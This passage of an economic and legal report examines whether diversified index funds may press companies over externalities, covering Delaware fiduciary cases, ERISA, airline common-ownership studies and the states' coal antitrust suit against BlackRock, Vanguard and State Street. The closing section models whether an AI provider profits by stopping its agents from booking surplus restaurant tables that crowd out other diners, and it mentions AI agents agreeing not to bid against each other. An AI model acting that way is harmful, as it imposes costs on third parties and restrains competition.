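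The conflict also arises in banking. In Gordon's example of the bank and the activist, the activist's plan added $4 billion to the bank's value and cost the whole market $8 billion on average. A fund that held only bank shares would side with the activist unless banks bore more than half of that $8 billion.

### Voting each fund separately

Tallarita reads the law to mean that the manager should vote each fund's shares in that fund's interest, even if its votes cancel out. How much this would weaken a campaign depends on the manager. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, describe a $2 billion BlackRock energy fund with about 23% of its money in Exxon. That is roughly $460 million of shares, or about 3% of BlackRock's total stake in the company, so BlackRock could let the fund vote the other way with little effect on the campaign. The effect would be larger at State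 Street, because its energy fund holds more than twice as much in oil shares as its S&P 500 fund does.

Separate voting also doesn't address private meetings. One stewardship team can't reasonably ask Exxon's executives to cut production on behalf of some funds and keep pumping on behalf of others. Index fund managers usually have a central office that decides on votes and meetings for the whole firm.

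Condon sees this centralization as an advantage, since a central office will tend to do what is best for all the funds together. She also thinks the legal risk is low. The SEC had brought only one case over conflicted voting by a manager, in 2009, and a manager can usually give a plausible business reason for its vote. Tallarita replies that managers also risk losing investors, who can take their money out of a fund. He accepts that this threat doesn't prevent every abuse, but thinks it would probably deter a manager from openly and repeatedly harming the companies in one of its funds. If Exxon and Chevron shares fell by 20%, BlackRock's energy fund would lose about 8% of its value from those two companies alone. Kahan and Rock expect that competitors would quickly offer energy funds that promised loyalty to their own investors.

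This seems right for a campaign that openly sacrifices oil companies, but it is less convincing for one vote among thousands, which few investors in an energy fund would hear about.

### The proposal at BlackRock

In December 2021 The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that campaigns for portfolio primacy, submitted a shareholder proposal asking BlackRock to adopt the strategy openly and move away from traditional stewardship, which looks at companies one at a time. The nonprofit says it aims to put vital social and environmental systems ahead of the profits of individual companies. SEC staff addressed the proposal in a letter to BlackRock in April 2022. BlackRock did not make portfolio primacy its policy.

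A manager that presses one company to behave well may worry about falling behind other managers if competitors take that company's business. Rick Alexander, who founded The Shareholder Commons, argues that the manager's returns will still look respectable because other large managers own much the same companies, so their funds will suffer too. This should reassure the manager, but its clients will still have lost money.

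The proposal also went to the wrong people, because BlackRock's shareholders own the management firm, while the money in the funds belongs to the firm's clients. A majority of shareholders could perhaps have changed what the firm says about stewardship, but they couldn't have released it from its duty to the investors in its energy fund.

### A board's duty to its own company

If a manager overcomes these obstacles and persuades a company's directors to help the rest of the portfolio, the directors face a legal problem of their own. Kahan and Rock argue that American corporate law has a "single firm focus", under which directors must pursue the value of their own company on behalf of all its shareholders and ignore whatever else those shareholders own.

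Courts have seldom had to say this explicitly, but Kahan and Rock find that many decisions rely on it. In a 1986 case, the cosmetics company Revlon had favored a bidder that promised to support the price of some notes Revlon had issued. Most of the noteholders were probably also shareholders, because 87% of the shareholders had taken part in an offer to swap shares for notes only a month before the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board should have ignored the noteholders' interests, even though the shareholders would have gained through the notes they owned.

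An older case comes even closer to portfolio primacy. In 1877 a majority shareholder in a Georgia company wanted it to stop charging tolls on its bridge, which would have benefited the shareholder in other ways. The court refused, because the company had to run the bridge for the profit of all its shareholders. The main exception is a subsidiary with a single owner. Its directors should serve the parent company, since there are no other shareholders to hurt.

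Shareholders have more freedom than directors. They may generally vote in their own interest, so an index fund can support a climate proposal at Exxon because it will help the fund's other holdings. But most such proposals are only requests, so the directors still have to decide whether to act. The more openly supporters have said that a proposal will cost the company money, the harder it is for directors to adopt it.

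### Stewardship with and without tradeoffs

Much therefore depends on whether a campaign makes the target company poorer. Kahan and Rock illustrate this tradeoff with figures from Condon's article. If BlackRock got Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40% and their shares fell by 20%, it would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of its portfolio, a net gain of $3.4 billion. The gain disappears if increased output from other producers cancels more than 35% of the benefit. One study that Kahan and Rock cite estimated the replacement at around 50%, which would turn the gain into a loss of about $1.5 billion.

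Now suppose that Exxon could cut its emissions by 4% at no cost, by dropping projects that were barely worth doing, and that this would add $970 million to the value of BlackRock's other holdings. BlackRock wouldn't need to estimate the climate damage, because any benefit would justify the request. Exxon's directors could approve the cut without harming their company. Kahan and Rock think that universal owners have a clear reason to ask for such changes, but that these changes can't reduce emissions by much.

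They then imagine the boldest possible tradeoff campaign, in which the Big Three jointly elect new boards at Exxon and Chevron to carry out the 40% cut. The new directors could be personally liable, because Delaware lets a company's charter shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. A court might also treat the Big Three as a controlling group with duties to the other shareholders, or hold them liable for helping the directors breach theirs. Investors who together own more than 10% of a company may also have to hand over any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. Index funds trade constantly as money comes in and goes out, so this rule alone would make the campaign very unattractive.

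Kahan and Rock acknowledge that nobody would do this. A careful manager acts alone and gives reasons that concern the company, and a board can defend quite large cuts as protecting the company's reputation or preparing it for stricter laws. In 2021, for example, BlackRock supported a proposal asking Exxon whether its lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement, and said it was concerned about Exxon's reputation. Kahan and Rock suspect that BlackRock also had the rest of its portfolio in mind. But they don't believe any manager could present a 20% fall in Exxon's share price as good for Exxon, and they could not find any campaign that had openly proposed a tradeoff.

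They also looked for signs of hidden portfolio motives in the 2021 vote on Exxon's board, in which Engine No. 1 won three seats. Among Exxon's 30 largest shareholders, the four known to have backed management all had a larger share of their money in Exxon than the median holder did. This fits the theory but is very weak evidence, because three of the four had between 0.53% and 0.58% of their holdings in Exxon, close to its 0.59% share of the broad American market. In this respect they were about as diversified as Vanguard, which voted for some of the challengers.

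### Gordon's reply

Gordon replied to Kahan and Rock in 2023 that a pure single-firm focus doesn't exist, because courts and boards have long accommodated what particular shareholders want.

Gordon's first evidence is how courts treat controlling shareholders. Sinclair Oil owned most of a Venezuelan subsidiary and made it pay out nearly all of its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary without the cash to look for oil elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. In a 1994 case, the family that controlled Katy Industries had offered to buy out the other shareholders at $25.75 a share. When another bidder offered $27.80 a share for the whole company, the family refused to sell, and the court would not make the board dilute the family's stake to get the deal through. Gordon asks why a board that may accommodate a controlling family may not also accommodate a majority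 of diversified investors.

He also points to policies that large investors apply to every company they own. These investors have pressed boards to put all their directors up for election each year, instead of a third at a time. Evidence from Massachusetts, which passed a law requiring staggered elections, suggests that some companies do better with them. Investors push for annual elections anyway, because they expect the policy to work on average and studying each company would cost too much.

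Gordon then describes a chemical company with a dirty but lawful plant. An activist wins control of the board with the support of institutional investors and replaces the plant with a cleaner, less profitable one. Gordon doubts that any shareholder could successfully sue. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess directors who act in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. He would leave the question to shareholders, who can vote the directors out if they dislike the result. People who bought shares knew, or could have known, that diversified funds owned most of the company.

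### How far the reply succeeds

The cases about controlling shareholders support less than Gordon suggests. Sinclair's subsidiary paid every shareholder the same dividend per share, so the small shareholders got their part of the cash. The court was much stricter about a broken contract between Sinclair and the subsidiary, because only Sinclair gained from the breach. The family at Katy Industries declined to sell its own shares, which Kahan and Rock agree a shareholder may do. By contrast, somebody who owned only Exxon shares would get nothing in return if those shares lost 20% of their value.

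The policy on annual elections is a better precedent, but it differs from a tradeoff because the investors who promote it don't know which companies it will hurt. They can honestly tell each board that it will probably help its company, whereas nobody could tell Exxon's board that about the 40% cut.

Voting is also a poor safeguard for shareholders who lose from the sacrifice. If diversified funds own most of the shares and gain from it, they will reelect the directors who made it. The toll bridge had the same problem, since the majority shareholder would presumably have won any vote. Gordon's point that buyers know who owns a company is reasonable for somebody who bought shares last year, but less so for a founder or an employee who has held them since before the index funds invested.

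Gordon's argument is stronger on what boards can do in practice. Kahan and Rock accept that directors are unlikely to be liable if they give a reasonable explanation of how a cut helps their own company, so they agree with Gordon about most likely campaigns. A large bank can easily give that explanation, because it is the first to suffer if it takes too much risk and fails. An oil company would find it much harder. Gordon suggests that its directors could cut emissions to help avert a climate catastrophe that would ruin their own company too. But Exxon accounts for only a percent or two of world emissions, so its cut would hardly change the odds of a catastrophe unless many other companies followed.

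### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

A Delaware court took up the question when James McRitchie, a campaigner for shareholder rights, sued Meta's directors and officers, including Mark Zuckerberg. The Shareholder Commons supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), an article on a website for corporate lawyers.

McRitchie started from the Delaware courts' frequent statement that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". Institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of these investors were broadly diversified. McRitchie concluded that Meta's directors had to consider these investors' whole portfolios, and therefore the economy. He alleged that the directors had instead pursued Meta's profits at everybody else's expense, for example by leaving Instagram unchanged after the company's own research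 linked it to mental health problems among teenagers. He proposed that if the court thought this rule too sweeping for every company, it could try the rule first at those large enough to affect the whole economy.

He added that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock. On this view, they would have to prove in court that their decisions were fair to diversified shareholders.

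Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* on April 30, 2024. He wrote that "its stockholders" obviously means people in their role as investors in that one company, a point he considered so basic that no Delaware court had needed to make it. He drew on Kahan and Rock's analysis and on a long line of Delaware Supreme Court decisions that assume the single-firm model. A lower court can't overturn those decisions. The plaintiff appears not to have appealed.

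Laster accepted that companies can profit by harming others, but doubted that McRitchie's rule was the right remedy. Under it, directors could have escaped the alleged conflict by diversifying their own investments. If they had not, shareholders could have sued over any decision that seemed to help the company but harm the economy, and judges would have had to decide whether it did.

He also gave a practical reason for leaving externalities to other kinds of law. Delaware is a small state, and a company that dislikes its rules can incorporate elsewhere. But Delaware treats directors as disloyal if they knowingly break the law to make money, so when a government bans a harmful practice, corporate law backs up the ban.

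Delaware lets companies adopt the other model by writing a duty to diversified investors into their charters. This is realistic for a new company whose founders believe in the idea, but at Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to block such a change.

The ruling means shareholders can't force directors to serve the whole portfolio, but lawyers disagree about whether directors may choose to. In *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta, describes directors' duty as maximizing the long-term value of their own corporation. Gordon replied in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, that the court was right to reject compulsion but had overemphasized the single firm. In his view, boards may still decide which externalities to avoid, and shareholders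 can judge the result.

McRitchie asked only for a ruling that directors must protect their shareholders' other investments, so Laster didn't have to decide whether a board may choose to do so. But his reasoning makes it riskier for directors to say openly that they are lowering their company's value to help those investments. A board that wants to curb the harm its company does would be wise to record how doing so helps the company.

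### Pension plans

American pension law is stricter still. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most retirement plans that private employers provide, but not those of state and city governments. Kahan and Rock explain that it imposes a "sole interest" rule, which requires the people who run a plan to act only for its members. A trustee who acts partly for somebody else's benefit breaches this rule even if the members also gain.

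This doesn't rule out portfolio primacy altogether. If a plan holds a single index fund and a campaign makes that fund more valuable, the members benefit. But if the plan also offers an energy fund, the plan's managers are not allowed to sacrifice the interests of the members who chose it.

The rule also narrows what counts as a benefit. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA requires plans to pursue financial benefits for their members, meaning their retirement income. A plan's managers could therefore consider the effect on the nurse's pension, but not the flood risk to the nurse's house.

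*Spence v. American Airlines* shows how this can affect stewardship. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline in 2023 over its workers' retirement plans. BlackRock managed part of the plans' money, and Spence objected to how it used its votes to promote environmental and social goals. In January 2025 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that American had been disloyal to its workers. He found that it had let its own corporate goals and its ties to BlackRock, one of its large shareholders, influence how it oversaw the plans. But he also found that American had not been careless, because it had supervised the plans' investment managers much as other employers do.

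In September 2025 O'Connor awarded the workers no damages, because they had not proved that the plans lost money. But he ordered American not to let anyone vote on the plans' behalf in pursuit of nonfinancial goals.

A manager that follows portfolio primacy could answer that its goal is financial. That answer would be most persuasive for a vote against a bank's proposal to borrow more, where the danger to members' savings is easy to explain. For a cut in oil production, the manager would need to show that the plan's own investments would probably gain, and estimates of how much climate damage reaches a portfolio vary too widely for most managers to show this with confidence. An employer worried about being sued could more simply hire a manager that avoids such campaigns.

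## Telling the control of harm from the restraint of competition

A campaign that satisfies a fund's investors and a company's board can still break antitrust law, which protects competition. A fare cut by one airline is a kind of harm to someone who owns shares in every airline, because it takes passengers from the others. A diversified owner can therefore want less competition for the same reason it wants less pollution, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

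### Two airlines with the same owner

Suppose two airlines fly the same route. Each carries 1,000 passengers a week at $200, and each passenger costs $100 to carry. If the first airline lowers its fare to $180, it takes 400 passengers from the second and attracts 100 people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

| | Weekly effect of the fare cut |
|---|---|
| First airline's profit | +$20,000 |
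| Second airline's profit | −$40,000 |
| Passengers | +$25,000 |
| Society | +$5,000 |

The 1,000 passengers who would have flown with the first airline anyway save $20 each, and the other 500 gain about $10 each on average.

An investor who owns only the first airline wants the fare cut. A fund that owns 5% of both airlines loses $1,000 a week from it, so it would rather the fare stayed at $200. Keeping the fare up meets the gain condition, as the cement maker's filters did, because it costs one company $20,000 and saves another $40,000. The two cases differ in D, the effect on people outside the portfolio, who got cleaner air from the filters but lose $25,000 from the higher fare.

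A fund that holds the whole market also owns companies whose staff fly on business, and Gordon points out that an airline cartel takes some of its profit from them. He doubts that overcharging passengers would benefit a diversified owner, since airlines earn their highest margins on business travelers. But in this example the fund would favor the lower fare only if companies in its portfolio received more than 80% of the passengers' gain. Losses at these companies weaken the fund's motive to support a cartel, but would reverse it only in an industry that sells almost entirely to other companies in the portfolio.

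### The study of airline fares

In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) looked for this effect on American air routes. Common ownership means the same investors hold large stakes in competing firms.

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results, so two airlines with half a route each score 5,000. The economists added a term for shared owners, built from the profit weights that describe how much one company counts another's profit:

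added concentration = sum, over every pair of airlines in each direction, of (share of one × share of the other × profit weight)

If both weights are 0.5, the extra term adds 2,500 points for the two equal airlines. In the economists' data, the term was about ten times the increase that American merger guidelines at the time presumed likely to enhance market power.

They then compared each route with itself between 2001 and 2014 and found that fares tended to rise when the extra term did. Their estimates implied that common ownership made fares on the average route 3% to 7% higher, or about $6 to $13 on a $200 ticket.

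Investors might have bought airline shares because they expected fares to rise, so the economists also studied an event that had little to do with airlines. In 2009 BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager, and so combined the two firms' airline stakes. Fares rose more on routes where the deal increased common ownership more.

### Why other economists dispute it

The extra term can change even when nobody buys or sells stock. If one airline has 90% of a route and the other 10%, and both weights are 0.5, the term is 900. If the smaller airline grows until they split the route evenly, the term rises to 2,500. Whatever changed the market shares, such as a new hub or a jump in demand, may also have changed the fares.

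In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the two parts of the measure and reported that the link with fares came from market shares, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. The result was also sensitive to how bankrupt airlines were treated. Shareholders have little say in a bankrupt airline while creditors and a judge are in charge, and several of the largest American airlines went bankrupt during those years. Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017) had estimated a model of how airlines set fares, instead of using the concentration measure, and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

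The BlackRock deal has a different weakness as evidence. It took place during a financial crisis that hurt some companies much more than others. *Does Common Ownership Really Increase Firm Coordination?* (Lewellen and Lowry, 2021) found that studies based on mergers of investment firms had probably mistaken effects of the crisis for effects of ownership. After correcting for this, the paper found little robust evidence that common ownership changes what companies do.

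Azar has defended the airline result, but Azar and Vives (2021) suggests that index funds are not responsible for it. In that study, fares were higher where investors other than the Big Three held competing airlines, and lower where the Big Three did. This fits Gordon's point about business travelers, since an owner of the whole economy gains something from cheap flights and an investor with a large stake in airlines does not. The finding is still a correlation, open to some of the same objections.

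Evidence from other industries is mixed too. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson tested the idea on breakfast cereal and found that prices were more consistent with companies pursuing their own profit than with companies serving shared owners. The 2026 papers by Irizawa and Miyashita don't settle the matter, because neither tests whether companies act on their owners' overlapping interests. The theoretical reason to worry is sound, but the evidence that index funds have raised prices is weak.

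### How an owner could affect a fare

A fund manager would struggle to influence fares directly, because its small stewardship team couldn't follow prices on thousands of routes. Gordon cites research finding that asset managers are very reluctant to use their votes and meetings to maintain informal cartels.

Common ownership can also weaken competition less directly, through executives' pay. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) found that in industries with more common ownership, executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance. Executives paid this way have less reason to cut costs and win customers from competitors, even if no investor mentions prices to them. Shared owners may not intend this effect, as they might just watch less closely how boards set pay.

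Hemphill and Kahan (2020) considered another possibility, that investors stay silent. A fund could press airlines to improve their management, which helps its portfolio, but say nothing when an airline passes up a chance to start a price war. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell this silence from ordinary passivity.

Other shareholders push for competition. An activist hedge fund that owns one airline and none of its competitors will support a fare cut that adds to that airline's profit. Gordon also thinks executives would complain less about pressure for short-term profit if their owners let them avoid competition. That argument is less convincing, because the quickest way to satisfy such pressure may be to raise prices.

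### Gordon's answer and a cut in coal output

Gordon concedes that systematic stewardship "may indeed restrict output and raise prices". He defends it by arguing that a cartel enriches shareholders by making customers poorer, whereas lower systematic risk also protects workers and consumers. In Condon's example, BlackRock's clients gain $3.4 billion from lower emissions at Exxon, and Gordon notes that, under standard assumptions, the benefit to society is $913 billion.

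Coal is a hard test of this defense. Suppose listed coal companies sell 100 million tons a year at $40 a ton, and each ton costs $30 to mine. Their investors persuade them to cut output by 10%, and the price rises to $48. Burning a ton of coal releases roughly two tons of carbon dioxide. If each ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, the cut prevents $2 billion of harm, provided nobody else mines or burns more coal. The table compares this cut with a tax of $8 a ton that producers pass on in full.

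| Yearly effect ($m) | Investors cut output | Government taxes coal |
|---|---|---|
| Coal companies' profit | +620 | −100 |
| Coal buyers | −760 | −760 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | +720 |
| Climate damage prevented | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| Society | +1,860 | +1,860 |

Gordon's defense holds for society as a whole, which gains the same amount either way. But the investors' version also moves a lot of money from coal buyers to shareholders. If companies in the portfolio bear 6% of climate damage, the share calculated earlier from PRI's figures, preventing that damage is worth $120 million to their owners. The owners gain five times as much from the higher price of coal, and even an investor who cared nothing about the climate would want the same cut.

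The people who bear the losses are also different from those who benefit. Households face higher power bills now, and some miners lose their jobs, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and later decades. A bank that borrows less is an easier case for Gordon, because the workers and borrowers it affects are among those a crash would hurt.

### The states' lawsuit over coal

On November 27, 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in a federal court in Texas. Their complaint, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), accuses the managers of holding down coal supplies while demand for electricity grew. It alleges that coal producers obeyed "the commands of Larry Fink", BlackRock's chief executive, and the other managers instead of the market. An amended complaint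 in January 2025 brought the number of states to 13.

The states rely on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares where doing so may substantially lessen competition. It exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment" and don't use them to reduce competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The states say the managers agreed to press coal companies to mine less and to reveal their future output, which would make it easier for the companies to limit production together.

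In May 2025 the federal government's two antitrust agencies sided with the states in a court filing. The Justice Department said it was their first formal statement in federal court on how antitrust law applies to common shareholdings. The agencies said that the exemption protects most index investing and useful advice on corporate governance, but not managers who use shares in competing companies to encourage cuts in output across a market. The department also linked the filing to President Trump's orders to increase energy production, including coal, so the agencies were defending a coal policy as well as a reading of the law.

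### The ruling in August 2025

The managers asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) let all the federal antitrust claims proceed and dismissed only three state-law claims. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling means only that the states may try to prove their case.

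The court found it plausible that the three managers had enough influence. Together they owned about 25% to 34% of each of seven of the nine coal producers in the case, and the Supreme Court had held in 1957 that DuPont's 23% stake in General Motors was enough to break the law. However, DuPont was a single shareholder, while the coal stakes were split among three firms.

The states cited several things as evidence that the managers used this influence, including the climate groups the managers had joined, their public statements, their meetings with coal companies, and BlackRock's and State Street's votes against some directors. BlackRock said, for example, that it had opposed directors because a company's climate disclosures were inadequate. A demand for disclosure is not itself a demand to mine less, but the court connected the two through the climate groups' goals. It accepted for now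 the states' claim that a coal company cannot realistically reach those goals without cutting production.

The states' evidence of harm comes from the markets for thermal coal, which power plants burn, and for coal from the southern Powder River Basin, a large mining area in the American West.

| Change from 2019 to 2022 | Thermal coal | Powder River Basin coal |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | +25.5% | +21.2% |
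| Output of the listed companies | −19.2% | −18.2% |
| Output of privately held companies | not given | +6.1% |

The managers replied that 2019 is the wrong starting point, because the pandemic reduced demand for coal in 2020. Measured from 2020, output in both markets rose. The three managers didn't join the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative until 2021, so part of the fall in output from 2019 came before the conduct that the states emphasize most. (BlackRock and State Street had joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020.) The states answered that 2019 shows a normal market, and that by 2022 private companies had passed their 2019 output while listed companies were still far below theirs. The court left this dispute for later.

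The comparison with private companies is the states' best evidence, since both groups faced the same pandemic and similar prices, but it is far from proof. Mines differ in their costs, their contracts and how easily they can expand, and natural gas became much more expensive in 2021 and 2022, which would have raised coal prices anyway. To win, the states will have to show that the listed companies would have mined more if their largest shareholders had said nothing.

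The court called the allegation of an agreement among the managers "a close call". There was no direct evidence of one, but BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the Net Zero initiative on the same day, State Street had joined a few weeks later, and all three had moral and financial motives to see less coal mined. The court added that a good motive doesn't excuse a restraint of trade. Gordon's defense therefore has little force in an antitrust court, even if he is right about who benefits.

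The court stressed that the states were challenging what the managers had allegedly done with their shares, not simply their ownership of competing companies, so the ruling doesn't make ordinary index investing illegal. The court knew of no earlier decision on whether overlapping shareholdings can break the Clayton Act. BlackRock called the case "an absurd theory", according to ESG Today's *Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*.

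### Vanguard's settlement and the remaining case

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied doing anything unlawful but agreed to pay $29.5 million and to follow "Passivity Commitments" for five years, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. For its American funds, Vanguard will not urge any company to take a particular step to reduce carbon emissions. It will not threaten to sell shares to influence a company. It also agreed to leave PRI, the UN-backed investor network.

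These promises matter more than the money because they rule out most of what Condon hoped common owners would do about the climate. They may not rule out Gordon's bank case, because Vanguard must vote only for the best long-term returns of each fund's investors, and an index fund could oppose a bank's risky plan for that reason.

State Street said Vanguard's settlement didn't change its view that the lawsuit was "baseless and without merit", according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). In March 2026, State Street and BlackRock asked the judge to narrow the case. They argued that claims based on what electricity buyers paid are too far removed from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed the request in April, and the Climate Litigation Database still listed no decision on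 it in September. The case against the two managers appears to be pending in December 2026. No court has yet decided whether Vanguard, State Street or BlackRock did what the states allege.

Regulators have added to the pressure. In October 2026 the SEC decided not to charge the Big Three over the 2021 vote on Exxon's board (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). But the SEC suggested in its report on Climate Action 100+ that managers who join such campaigns could lose the right to file the short form for passive investors.

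### Questions that separate the two restraints

A fund that wants to curb harm without restraining competition can ask who pays, whether output falls, and whether a public rule would aim at the same result.

| Restraint | Who pays? | Does output fall? | Would a public rule aim at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical plant treats its waste | Mainly the plant's owners | Hardly | Yes, a pollution limit |
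| A large bank borrows less | The bank's owners and perhaps some borrowers | Lending may fall a little | Yes, a capital rule |
| Airlines keep fares at $200 | Passengers | Yes | No |
| Coal companies mine less | Coal and power buyers | Yes | Governments disagree |

The most useful question is who pays, because a company that curbs a real harm usually bears much of the cost itself. Where a restraint raises prices, the fund can check whether it would still want the restraint without the extra income from them. In the coal example, selling 10 million fewer tons at the old price of $40 would cost the companies $100 million. The portfolio's $120 million gain from a better climate would just cover this. If other mines replaced more than a sixth of the coal, the climate gain would fall below $100 million, and the fund would profit only because buyers paid more. Airlines that kept fares up would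 fail this check, as would AI agents that agreed not to bid against one another.

A fall in output doesn't prove that a restraint is harmful, since a carbon tax lowers output too. But it is a good reason to look for another remedy. Coal mines leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and investors could ask every mining company to capture it. The companies would pay for the equipment and could sell nearly as much coal as before. Investors who instead ask competing companies to reveal how much they plan to produce help them coordinate, whatever the purpose.

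The question about public rules needs care because governments sometimes restrict competition themselves. Until 1978, for example, an American agency controlled airline fares and kept many of them high. The useful comparison is with a rule meant to reduce harm to outsiders, such as a pollution limit. Governments can disagree even about such rules. In 2025 the American government wanted more coal, while many others had promised to burn less. Investors who push for a cut that their own government opposes can't claim to be filling in for a law it just hasn't passed yet. They can still campaign openly for a carbon tax, which in the coal example would prevent as much damage and give the public $720 million that would otherwise go to the coal companies' shareholders.

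## Calculating an AI provider's stake in harm among its own agents

A company that runs AI agents for millions of people can stop all the agents from using a harmful tactic by changing its software. But it will profit from the change only if enough of the people harmed are its customers and their losses reduce its earnings.

### A model of one tactic

Suppose an agent reserves six restaurant tables and later cancels five. The extra choice is worth $10 to the user but costs other diners $30 in total, because they find the restaurants full. These numbers are illustrative, and the model below is this report's own. At first, it leaves out what the restaurants lose.

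Call the user's gain g and the harm to others h. If a provider serves a share s of all diners, and its customers are as likely as anyone else to be turned away, then s × h of the harm falls on its own customers. Suppose its revenue rises by r for each dollar its customers gain and falls by r for each dollar they lose, since satisfied customers stay longer and pay more. Finally, let L be the revenue it loses to rivals whose agents still reserve six tables. Giving up the tactic pays when:

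r × (s × h − g) > L

If no customers leave, L is 0 and the provider gains whenever s × h exceeds g. This condition is close to the investor's, with customers in place of companies. With g at $10 and h at $30, the provider breaks even when it serves a third of all diners. The table shows what the provider gains each time an agent holds back, if r is 0.1 and no customers leave.

| Provider's share of diners | Harm its customers avoid | Customers' net gain | Provider's gain |
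|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 | −$7 | −$0.70 |
| 33% | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $15 | +$5 | +$0.50 |
| 100% | $30 | +$20 | +$2.00 |

Society gains $20 in every row, but a provider with a tenth of the diners would lose money by holding its agents back.

Even a provider with half of the agents gains little from restraint. If each customer pays $20 a month and would use the tactic once a month, restraint adds $6 a year to the $240 that the provider collects from each customer. The provider loses that whole gain if about 2.5% of its customers switch to a rival whose agents still reserve six tables.

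Rivals can also undo the benefit without winning any customers, because their agents may take the tables that the restrained agents leave free. At a 50% share, the provider's customers are better off only if rivals replace less than a third of the harm that the provider's agents stop causing.

A rule that bound every provider would change the result. Suppose all diners use an agent and the rule stops every agent from booking six tables. The average customer gives up $10 and avoids $30, whichever provider they use, and nobody can switch to an agent that still books six. At a rate of 0.1, even a provider with 1% of diners gains $2 per customer, so a small provider that would lose by acting alone has a reason to support a common rule. A rule from a government or the restaurants would be safer, since an agreement among competing providers could raise the same antitrust problems as the alleged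 agreement over coal.

### How many people the agents serve

No personal agent is known to serve close to a third of the population. Meta's Muse, which browses the web, sends email and buys things for its user, became available in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people there had set it up, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In its first weeks, Muse had more than 4 million weekly users, counting any kind of use, and more than 3 million who gave it at least one instruction, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

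On December 2, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to everyone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, and it now offers them on its business plans too (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Roughly 100 million people could therefore use a Dot, though probably far fewer do. SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early November (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*).

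The table turns some of these counts into shares, using populations of about 385 million for the United States and Canada and 8.3 billion for the world. The last column shows how much harm a tactic must do per dollar its user gains before the provider would make money by giving up the tactic. These thresholds assume that the harm falls on people at random, gains and losses count equally, and no customers leave.

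| Customers counted | Number | Share of population | Harm needed per $1 of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, weekly users soon after launch | 4 million | 1.0% of US and Canada | $96 |
| Muse, people who set it up | 10 million | 2.6% of US and Canada | $39 |
| ChatGPT, paying subscribers | 100 million | 1.2% of the world | $83 |
| ChatGPT, all weekly users | 1.2 billion | 14% of the world | $7 |

Reserving six tables does $3 of harm for each dollar of gain, so it falls short in every row.

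But the harm rarely falls on people at random. OpenAI suggests that a Dot can watch for apartments that fit its user's budget. People who compete for the same small apartments in San Francisco are probably much more likely than average to use an agent. If 40% of them used Dots, OpenAI's share of that market would be 40%, regardless of its share worldwide. A provider could therefore gain from restraining its agents in a few crowded markets long before it would gain from restraining them everywhere.

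The shares may also grow quickly. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

Meta has already passed the one-third mark if we count the people who use its products. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. That is about 44% of the world's people, so any harm Muse does will often fall on somebody who uses another Meta product. But a diner who can't get a table is unlikely to give up WhatsApp because of it. Such losses would hardly change Meta's revenue, so counting them raises s without giving Meta much more reason to act.

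### Customers who see the wins but not the harm

In the model so far, a customer's gain and a customer's loss count equally. In practice, the provider may hear much more about the gains. A user whose agent books a good table gets a message about it, while a user who has been crowded out sees only that the restaurant is full and can't tell whether other people's agents or ordinary Saturday demand filled it.

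Suppose the provider's revenue changes by 10 cents for each dollar of gain but by only 2 cents for each dollar of harm from other people's agents. Giving up the tactic now pays when:

0.02 × s × h − 0.1 × g > L

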